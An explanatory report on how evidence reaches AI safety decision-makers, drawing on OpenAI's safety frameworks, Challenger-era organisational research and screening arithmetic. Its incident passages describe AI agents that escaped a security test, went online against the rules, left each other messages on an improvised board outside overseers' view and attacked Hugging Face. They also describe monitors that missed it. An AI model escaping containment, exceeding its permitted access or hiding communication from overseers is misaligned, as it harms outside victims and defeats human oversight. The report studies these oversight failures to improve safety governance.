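# How AI developers screen incident reports, red-team findings and research results before safety decisions

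## Who makes AI safety decisions and what evidence is meant to reach them

Companies that develop advanced AI models have to judge whether each major step with a model, such as releasing it to the public, is safe enough to take. The executives who make this judgment seldom test the model themselves. They rely on reports that staff write from a much larger body of test results, automated alerts, user complaints and research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published policies on catastrophic risk after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Lawmakers have begun to build such policies into reporting requirements.

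OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026 over a model called Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" ability in cyberattack. Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. After more tests, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model was above this threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it could find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without human direction. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level before, and it now had to decide whether to release one and with what safeguards.

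In July, AI agents (models that act by themselves through software tools) escaped from an OpenAI security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then had to decide which training runs to continue. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Before the attack, its staff had to decide whether to stop the test. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the company's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the security test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required".

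A developer whose model harms an outsider also has to decide when to notify the victim and whether to publish an account of the incident. In this case, OpenAI recognised that the agents were its own only after the victim, Hugging Face, had disclosed the attack. On 16 September OpenAI issued a framework for disclosing such events, promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

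### The evidence and the screens it passes

The evidence for these decisions comes from five sources. Automated monitors raise alerts when a model's actions or written reasoning look suspicious. Users submit complaints through support tickets and web forms. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, reveals weaknesses. Researchers inside and outside the company measure what models can do and how they tend to behave. Staff raise concerns about a model or about how colleagues are handling it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy the company wrote in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, lists versions of all five and adds regulators, the press and experience with models already in use.

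Almost all of this evidence has to pass four screens to reach the people who make safety decisions. A screen is any step at which a person, rule or program determines whether information goes further. The four are reporting, triage, interpretation and selection, and Not For Private Gain's account of the Hugging Face attack includes an example of each.

Reporting puts an observation in a form that others can read. It fails when nobody speaks up or no monitor is running, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) did not run on the security test in question. Triage sorts reports by urgency and severity and closes those that seem to need no action. The 27 June advice to let the test continue was a triage judgment. Interpretation settles what a report means. As early as May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents from separate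 test environments were leaving each other messages on an improvised message board, but did not grasp the significance. Selection determines which findings go into the material that decision-makers read. Outsiders know least about this last stage. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the board committee that oversees safety about the earlier containment failures.

It helps to separate two bodies of evidence. The available evidence is everything relevant that someone in the organisation, its logs or its contractors already holds. The admitted evidence is the part that the organisation accepts into the material for a decision. In May the agents' message board was available evidence, but nobody had yet connected it with any decision about the tests. (Available evidence can also shrink. When agent activity crashed the service that carried the board, OpenAI rebuilt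 the service and wiped the board as a side effect.)

The distinction bears on the lawsuit California brought in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. This untested allegation covers two rather different failures. If the signs were ignored, somebody able to act on them must have seen them. If they were missed, nobody in that position saw them, and better judgment at the top would not have helped.

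Developers still need screens, partly because of the volume of material. OpenAI now runs detectors on every token (a word or piece of a word) that its strongest models produce in reinforcement learning and in evaluations with tools, and it estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. No committee could read all the output. Some alerts will also be false alarms, reports that pass a screen although no serious problem exists, and each one that gets far enough can halt expensive work. Confidentiality is another reason. OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results, but the company withholds highly sensitive material, and it considers nuclear weapons a subject that nobody can fully study outside a classified setting. Time is also limited, since the board members who oversee safety at OpenAI do so part-time.

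Screening is necessary, but it will err in both directions. A screen strict enough to stop most false alarms will usually also stop some reports of real and serious problems. These missed signals are harder to count than false alarms, because developers rarely find out that a report they closed was right.

### The formal route to a release

Developers' published safety policies are similar in outline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight, though METR stresses that each policy takes its own approach to risk. Developers also borrow from each other. OpenAI notes that its two main safety reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework helped shape its criteria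 for choosing which risks to track.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets out the process that a model such as Astra must go through. It covers biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities, but only where they risk "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the High threshold significantly increases existing risks of such harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well.

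OpenAI's framework applies only to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safety report addresses. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no extra safeguards for models that it distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in ability. Ambiguous cases go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders.

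OpenAI first runs automated tests on a covered model, having set in advance the scores that would indicate a dangerous level of ability. Staff record the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any "noteworthy observations" that should affect how SAG interprets them. SAG can then conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. If the model scored below the preset levels, SAG can conclude that it has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. Or SAG can request a "deep dive", which may involve expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or evaluation by an outside body.

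OpenAI writes that the finding on a threshold reflects "the totality of available evidence". As terms are used here, that overstates the evidence behind the finding. SAG has access to the report and "all other relevant materials", and it can ask for more, but only if it knows there is something to ask for. Whoever decides which observations are noteworthy therefore has considerable influence over the outcome, and version 2 does not name the person or team that compiles the report.

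When a model has crossed a threshold, SAG also receives a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the remaining risk and any notable limits of the information. SAG weighs the report against the model's abilities and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It may recommend deployment, request further testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other deployment conditions or stronger protections. These options do not include a recommendation never to release the model, although the last could have the same effect for as long as nobody can build the protections. Under the framework, SAG is also meant to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

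SAG advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf and can reject SAG's recommendations. It can also decide without SAG's participation, and the framework states that SAG has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. SAG's independence therefore depends on the people it advises. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports SAG receives and SAG's reasoning, which is a modest check on leadership because there would be some record if it overrode SAG.

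The board provides the stronger check. In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an independent oversight committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Under the framework, the SSC can see the company's processes, review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. An October 2025 settlement with state regulators went further. Under the terms published by Delaware News (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company, its chair does not sit on the company's board, and it can halt a release even if the risk thresholds would permit it.

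In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said that his four-person panel was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the article gives a chatbot that harms people's mental health as an example. The Preparedness Framework's two reports don't cover that subject, because they deal only with severe harm in the three tracked areas. The committee has to learn about everything else through other channels or by asking questions itself.

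Kolter testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which relays the testimony, describes it as encouraging but notes that outsiders don't know which models were involved or why, and that there is no public sign of any staff dedicated to supporting the committee. Its four part-time directors are less able to use their power to stop a release effectively if the people they supervise prepare everything they read.

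### Where the written rules ran out

Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The document contains no such safeguards because OpenAI expected to revise it before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the revision. With the 2025 text still in place, OpenAI paused part of the work, tightened its controls and, according to Not For Private Gain, restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

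Not For Private Gain regards the controls as improvised. A defender could answer that OpenAI did specify them, though in blog posts rather than in the framework, and that the August pause was a real sacrifice. The framework does not settle whether that is enough, and OpenAI's leadership would have to decide. In August, OpenAI conceded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework and promised to revise the framework.

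The newer Frontier Governance Framework does not fill this gap. OpenAI (2026) presented it in May as an account of how its practices meet the law, with the Preparedness Framework remaining "the foundation". Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version and finds this worrying because breaching it, rather than the older one, exposes OpenAI to penalties in California. The complaint is partly right. The older framework commits OpenAI to outside testing when the company judges that a deployment warrants it and such testing is available. The newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit" outside input, and it applies mostly to models that the public can use. But it covers a wider range of harms, adding manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks and including single events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

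The framework also requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. A later report showing that one of those conditions has been met should then be hard to dismiss. For incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits, the framework refers to a separate response plan that governs triage and escalation (passing a report to someone with more authority to act on it). The SSC has only a minor role in the document, which is to see material changes to the text.

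Decisions about training have only recently had their own rules. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are to pause the activity. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since doubt is enough to stop the work. The process is also much faster than a release decision. For Astra, 25 days passed between OpenAI's first public warning about the model and its finding that the model was over the threshold.

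For longer runs, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* of 28 September argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would be modelled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this requirement an aspiration and is still working on the framework that would codify it.

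The most recent account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside customers. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC. This is looser than the 2025 framework, in which SAG reviews every covered deployment. The post covers more kinds of decision than the framework, so "may" could reflect that some of them are minor. It could also mean that SAG's review has become optional.

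The table shows who has which role at OpenAI, as far as its published policies and posts identify them.

| Decision | Who compiles the evidence | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Authors of the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports (team not named) | Chief executive or a designee | SAG, by advice; the SSC can halt a release; the board can reverse a decision |
| Pause a run or test after a top-priority alert | Automated monitors | Safety, security and research teams | Not named |
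| Report an incident to authorities | Incident response teams | Not named | Not named |
| Change the Frontier Governance Framework | Named senior officers and SAG propose changes | Legal department determines which updates the framework needs | The SSC and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, as overseers |

The rules for release decisions are by far the most complete. Outsiders cannot tell who makes decisions about incidents, even though a victim may be waiting for a response.

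### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI used to specify more clearly who compiles the evidence. The beta version of its framework made a single Preparedness team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting of risks, and for combining this work in regular reports to SAG, so one team did much of the interpretation and selection of evidence on catastrophic risk. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, about ten days after the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

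OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the technology site TNW, which added the denial on 18 August to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. Neither side disputes that senior staff inside existing teams now hold the responsibility, divided by subject, but they disagree about whether several leads who report to the same person still make up a team.

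OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that more capable models called for "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which cites the Financial Times. There is a decent case for this. TNW says a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed but not acted on, because the people who write the assessments are not those closest to the models. An analyst who sits with the engineers may hear about an odd result on the day it happens, which would help with reporting, the first screen.

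Critics worry that no single team now has a complete view of the risks, and that the staff who assess those risks work inside the teams that release the products. Two safety leaders also left their posts around the time of the change. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July, and Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on self-improving AI. Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team until he quit in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". One unnamed source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" about the company's focus.

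Leike's charge is about motive, and an organisation chart can't show whether it is true. The point about the whole picture is easier to assess, because OpenAI's framework gives an example. Version 2 warns that a model with strong cyber ability that can also act autonomously over long periods could get past the company's monitoring, which would compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. A cyber lead and a self-improvement lead might each have evidence of only one of these abilities and find nothing alarming in it.

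OpenAI reached its finding on Astra in the first week of August, after the reported break-up, so the new structure did not prevent it. But that finding concerned only one subject. When evidence crosses subjects, someone has to combine it before it reaches SAG, and by mid-August Jain was the only person OpenAI had publicly named whose role spanned subjects.

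## How losses add up when evidence passes several screens

A chain of fairly good screens can still lose most of the serious problems that enter it. Suppose staff and monitors report 90% of serious problems, triage keeps 70% of those reports open, analysts understand 80% of the reports that remain, and 60% of the findings they understand go into the material for the decision. Multiplying the four rates (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6) shows that only about 30% of serious problems reach the decision-makers. These rates are illustrative and were not measured at a real company.

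Because the pass rates multiply, high overall reliability is also hard to achieve. For 95% of serious problems to get through four equally good screens, each would have to pass almost 99% of those that reach it. Improving the weakest screen usually helps most. Raising the last screen's pass rate in the example from 60% to 80% would lift the overall chance to 40%, while perfect reporting at the start would lift it only to 34%.

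The calculation assumes that the screens act independently, so that a report that has passed one is no more likely than any other to pass the next. But screens often favour the same reports. If half of all serious problems are vivid and pass every screen, while the other half are subtle and have a 40% chance at each, a single screen would pass 70% of the total. Assuming independence, four screens would then pass about 24%. In fact 51% would pass all four, including every vivid problem but fewer than 3% of the subtle ones.

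A problem that leaves several traces has more chances to get through the screens. If each trace independently had a 30% chance of getting through, nine traces would give a 96% chance that at least one did. But a triage rule that closes the first report will probably close the next eight for the same reason.

### What a decision-maker can infer from silence

A committee learns something from hearing nothing about a model, but how much depends on how often reports of serious problems are lost before they reach it. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious problem, so the prior probability (the probability before any news comes in) is 20%. If 30% of serious problems reach the committee, it will hear about 6 of the 20. It can't distinguish the other 14 from the 80 models that have no problem, so hearing nothing about a model lowers the probability of a serious problem only from 20% to about 15%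 (14 of 94). If 95% of serious problems reached the committee, it would hear about 19 of the 20, and only 1 of the remaining 81 models, or about 1%, would have a serious problem.

This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If p is the prior probability of a serious problem and a is the chance that a warning about it reaches the committee, the probability of a serious problem after silence is p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)]. This formula assumes there are no false alarms. If 10% of the harmless models also set off an alarm that reached the committee, 72 of them would be silent instead of 80, and the probability of a serious problem after silence would rise from 15% to 16%. If harmless models set off such alarms as often as dangerous ones did, silence would not change the probability at all.

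So the statement that nobody raised a concern is strong support for a release if the company loses little evidence in screening, but very weak support if it loses a lot. A committee could estimate its losses by having staff plant known problems at the bottom of the chain and counting how many reach the committee.

### Reviewers in series and in parallel

Losses also depend on how an organisation arranges its reviewers. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compare two arrangements for reviewing investment projects, assuming that reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one unit can accept it. The same reasoning applies to safety reports if "accepting" a report means passing it on.

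Suppose each reviewer passes 80% of real problems and 10% of spurious ones, and the reviewers err independently. Two reviewers in series, who must both agree, pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of real problems and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of spurious ones. Two in parallel stop a report only if both reject it, so they pass 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of real problems and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of spurious ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 reports, of which 10 are real, and adds a panel of three that decides by majority.

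| Arrangement | Real problems passed | Spurious reports passed | Passed out of 1,000 reports (10 real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% | 8.0 real, 99 spurious |
| Two, both must agree | 64% | 1% | 6.4 real, 10 spurious |
| Two, either is enough | 96% | 19% | 9.6 real, 188 spurious |
| Three, majority decides | 90% | 3% | 9.0 real, 28 spurious |

The pair in parallel catches 3.2 more real problems than the pair in series but lets through 178 more false alarms, or about 56 for each extra problem caught. The parallel arrangement is better if missing one real problem is worse than dealing with 56 false alarms. That is clearly true when a false alarm takes an engineer an hour and the missed problem could hurt people, but much less obvious when each false alarm stops a large training run for a day. The balance also depends on the share of reports that are real. If that share were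 one in five, the parallel pair would let through only about two extra false alarms for each extra problem caught.

The majority panel makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer but requires more reading. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended their analysis to such panels and characterised the best size and level of consensus, given that each further evaluation uses resources. Their earlier paper also pointed out that structure influences the errors individuals make. A reviewer who knows that someone else will check the same report may well read it less carefully.

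Whether a series of reviewers is strict or lenient about danger depends on what they are approving. If four people must all approve a model's release, any one of them can stop it, so the approvals work like a parallel set of alarms. A space agency can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by grounding a safe one, and requiring more launch approvals makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) built a theory of reliable organisations that includes both kinds of error, and applied it to NASA before and after the agency lost a space shuttle in 1986.

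These results change when reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose that half of the real problems each reviewer misses are ones that neither could recognise. The parallel pair then passes 89% of real problems instead of 96%, and adding more reviewers with the same training and documents could not raise the figure above 90%. If the reviewers share all their errors, two of them perform exactly like one, however the organisation arranges them. OpenAI's board committee can halt a release on its own authority, which formally makes it a parallel safeguard. If it reads only what the Safety Advisory Group has read, it may have much the same blind spots.

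### Why people keep bad news to themselves

The pass rate at the first screen, reporting, depends partly on whether people will speak up. Psychologists call the general reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested it in 1970 with an experiment designed to rule out explanations other than the badness of the news itself, such as how the recipient had treated the messenger in the past, their roles, or any obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. People still tended to pass on good news and hold back bad news.

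*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes a later experiment that also removed the meeting between messenger and recipient. Researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card had a message of high or low importance that was either good or bad news for the person it was addressed to. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the message was important, and this pattern appeared in every city except Madrid. Returning a stranger's postcard is very different from telling a manager that a model is dangerous, but if the result carries over, it suggests that people hold back bad news most when it matters.

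Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about potential problems on a large scale. Their model is theoretical and not based on a study of data. It treats silence as a collective phenomenon that conditions in the organisation encourage and employees reinforce as they make sense of events together. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, which draws on the same research, attributes much of this silence to two beliefs: that speaking up will harm the employee, and that it won't change anything. The article cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

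*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) is an interview study of what employees keep quiet about. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, the interviewees were 40 full-time employees in various industries who had held their jobs for four years on average. NYU Stern's article reports that 85% of the working MBA students its authors interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. The institute's summary also gives 85%, so both figures probably come from the same small group and shouldn't be counted as separate evidence.

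The 85% is the share of people who had ever felt unable to speak, not the share of concerns they kept back, so 15% should not be used in the product rule as the pass rate for reporting. The interviews do support the idea that silence can be a sensible choice for the individual. An employee who expects a manager to react badly bears all the risk of speaking, while the organisation gets the benefit.

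### How Challenger's warning signs became normal

Bad news can also fail to reach decision-makers when nobody is hiding it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded this from studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cause was a failure of the O-rings, rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

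Vaughan expected to find misconduct. The presidential commission's report on the accident had given her the impression of "amoral, calculating managers", she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She then went through the records behind the report in the National Archives and concluded that the commission had misunderstood the technical language NASA's managers used. Her sources included 160 interviews conducted for the commission, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, and her own interviews. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* reports that she spent years studying engineering drawings and flight documents, tutored by the Morton Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly and NASA's Leon Ray, and came to describe the managers' rule violations as "alleged".

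In her 1996 book she named the process she had found "the normalization of deviance", and she describes it again in a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2023). O-ring damage, which the design did not allow for, first appeared on the second shuttle flight. Engineers examined it, calculated that the joint could tolerate more, and accepted it. That decision became the precedent for the next one. The warning signs were hard to read at the time. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one without, so a fix seemed to have worked. Some damage arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually damage became so frequent that it seemed normal, and NASA downgraded the problem in its official risk categories.

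In terms of the product rule, the pass rate for this kind of report fell with each flight, because each acceptance made the next report look less remarkable. Repeated success reinforced the belief that the design was safe, but the successful flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle. If the true risk had been one loss in 20 flights, a run that long would still have happened 29% of the time.

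Vaughan's other concept, structural secrecy, describes how an organisation's structure can conceal the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. NASA's launch review had four tiers and was adversarial and open to all, but its senior officials depended on the project groups for engineering information and analysis. The groups reported their sincere conclusion that the damage was acceptable, and the review ratified it. Reviewers who all start from the same analysis share its errors, so four tiers of review can be worth little more than one.

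The safety staff could not provide a second opinion. NASA had cut their numbers, and they relied on the agency for money and authority, so they could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only periodically. The commission found that the length of the critical items list made each entry seem less serious.

The night before the launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone for several hours. Nobody had told a safety representative about the call. Managers wanted more figures than the engineers had, and asked them to prove that it was unsafe to fly, when normally the engineers had to prove that it was safe. (OpenAI's 30-minute rule for urgent alerts places the burden on those who want to continue.) Some people on the edge of the discussion had relevant information but kept quiet because they did not feel entitled to offer it.

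### The argument over Vaughan's account

According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, the leading explanation before Vaughan's book was groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. The commission had blamed a flawed decision process and, for the most part, the managers who ran it. It called the failure to inform top officials a breakdown in communication. Vaughan objects that this label drew attention away from the structure that produced the breakdown.

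Others think that an emphasis on structure understates individual responsibility. An essay by Russell Boisjoly (not the engineer Roger Boisjoly), Ellen Foster Curtis and Eugene Mellican in *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) argues that people have greater obligations when they work in organisations, because an organisation's reach amplifies the consequences of what each person does. The essay is not a reply to Vaughan's book, and the two conflict less than they seem to. A manager can be culpable for overruling engineers on the last night even if years of accepted damage had made the decision seem routine. The two differ more on the remedy, with the essay calling for more conscientious people and the book for different reporting lines and independent funding for safety staff.

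Slater and Pomeroy (2024), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, object instead to explanations that rest on a single cause, such as the normalisation of deviance. They map NASA's hierarchy and its contractors with two methods for analysing whole systems. Their objection is fair to the way people often use the phrase, but less fair to Vaughan, whose chapter for NASA describes normalisation, structural secrecy and a "culture of production" under political and budget pressure as interacting causes.

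The best evidence for Vaughan's side is the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 to damage from falling foam, another fault that NASA's engineers had accepted flight after flight. After Challenger, the agency had tightened its procedures, tracked anomalies and let engineers take part in every level of launch review. But it had not followed the commission's recommendation to give its new headquarters safety office direct authority over the other safety offices, and the local offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. The loss of Columbia therefore shows that better procedures were not enough, but not whether the structural remedy would have worked, because NASA never fully tried it.

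Both cases are also disasters, chosen because the screens failed. NASA did stop flights for other faults, including a cracked fuel duct in the shuttle's main engine, and Vaughan warns that hindsight draws attention to whatever went wrong. Her account is good evidence of how a chain of reviews can lose a warning, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### When silence should count as bad news

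A well-known argument in economics makes silence alarming, whereas in the cases so far it has been at least mildly reassuring. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it, but may also say nothing. Suppose that quality runs from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and that buyers assume a silent seller's product is average, with a score of 5.5. Every seller with a 6 or better will then reveal the score. The silent sellers now have scores from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 reveal theirs too. That lowers the average to 2, so the sellers with a 3 reveal their scores, followed by those with a 2. In the end only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers are right to assume that a silent seller has the worst product.

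A committee deciding whether to release a model should therefore treat a missing test result as a bad one. A team that wants its model released would then show every result except the worst, even if no rule required it to.

The reasoning holds only under fairly demanding conditions, the most important being that the audience knows the evidence exists. If results fall evenly between 0 and 100 but nobody runs the test half the time, a silent team might have nothing to show, so the committee has less reason to be sceptical of silence. The same steps then imply that teams hide any result below about 41. If the committee knows that the test is run 90% of the time, they hide only results below about 24. A complete list of the tests staff have run therefore limits concealment even if it omits the results.

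The audience must also be able to check what it hears, since otherwise a team could claim a good score falsely. Disclosure has to be easy, and confidentiality can make it difficult or provide an innocent reason for leaving something out. OpenAI's practice of withholding highly sensitive test material from most employees is one such reason. The audience also has to notice what is missing and be sceptical about it, which is hard for part-time directors reading a long document.

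Finally, the argument requires that whoever stays silent knows what the evidence means and would benefit from showing it if it were good. This condition often fails inside a company. Someone who closes a report as harmless is not hiding a known problem, and neither were the NASA engineers who believed the O-ring damage was tolerable. The argument fits the last screen best, where whoever writes the safety report knows the results and chooses which ones to include.

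Under Bayes' rule, a missing result can raise or lower the probability of a serious problem, depending on how often teams share good and bad results. Suppose again that 20 of 100 models have a serious problem, but that the committee now expects a particular test result for each model. Teams with a bad result show it 30% of the time, as before, and teams with a clean result show it 95% of the time. The committee then receives no result for 14 dangerous models and only 4 harmless ones, so a missing result raises the probability of a serious problem from 20% to 78%. In the earlier case, where the committee did not expect clean results, a missing result lowered it to 15%. A committee that requires a result from every test can therefore learn much more from a missing one than a committee that asks only to hear about problems.

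## How alerts from training and testing are triaged

Several people usually handle an alert about a model in training or testing before it changes anything. After a monitor or an employee flags something odd, someone decides what kind of event it is, and an on-call responder (the person on duty for urgent problems) judges how severe it is. The owner of the run then has to be told, and the run either stops or continues. The review can end at any of these steps, and often should, because a company that tests models for dangerous abilities will see plenty of alarming behaviour that harms nobody.

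OpenAI had a written procedure for this, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to a two-page summary in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, staff use the plan to decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Response teams then investigate the cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if they think it necessary. A retrospective is optional.

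The summary sets no deadline for any step and does not identify who judges severity or who can stop a run, though the full plan may. OpenAI had a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and an AI agent that breaks into one of its developer's own servers could reasonably come under either plan.

### Who knew what between May and July

Almost everything the public knows about how OpenAI's staff handled the warning signs comes from OpenAI. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August includes a log of events timed to the minute. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour independently, but OpenAI was still examining its own handling of the warning signs when it published the report.

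ExploitGym and Artifactory both appear repeatedly in the log. ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit security holes, and OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to measure a model's full ability. Artifactory is a service that OpenAI hosted internally so that agents could install software without direct internet access. The agents' improvised message board was there.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they decided | Days until 20 July |
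|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team had seen an agent use the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No action that OpenAI has reported | 55 |
| 27 June | On-call responders had traced suspicious network scanning to ExploitGym | The run need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | Incident responders had found signs of an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | Rebuild the service; tests resumed on 7 July | 15 |
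| 11–13 July | Nobody is known to have noticed the intrusion at Hugging Face | Nothing | 9 to 7 |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of Hugging Face's breach, but not of its own part in it | Ask, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | 3 |
| 19 July | Responders had an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory | Stop the active ExploitGym runs | 1 |
| 20 July | Responders had connected OpenAI's agents with the breach | Tell Hugging Face and block the test | 0 |

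So OpenAI recognised what had happened about 55 days after the first human observation it has reported, which it dates to "around" 26 May, and 23 days after the June alert. An agent had posted the first message on the board on 12 May, about two weeks before anyone is known to have noticed.

In May the team saw agents using a software server as a noticeboard, which might have been only a curiosity, and accessing the internet where OpenAI had disabled it, which plainly broke the rules. Because of the delay, the board was still open when another training run began. The technology blogger Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of that run to 11 June, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The model in that run, apparently the one that later did most of the damage, could read what earlier models had left on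 the board. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication. Someone who escalated the May observation would have had 16 days to get the board closed before the run began.

The June alert got further in triage. A security tool detected a port sweep (a scan for ways into other machines), and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The responders advised that the run did not need to stop. If OpenAI's wording reflects what they understood that day, rather than what investigators worked out later, they already knew about the message board. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

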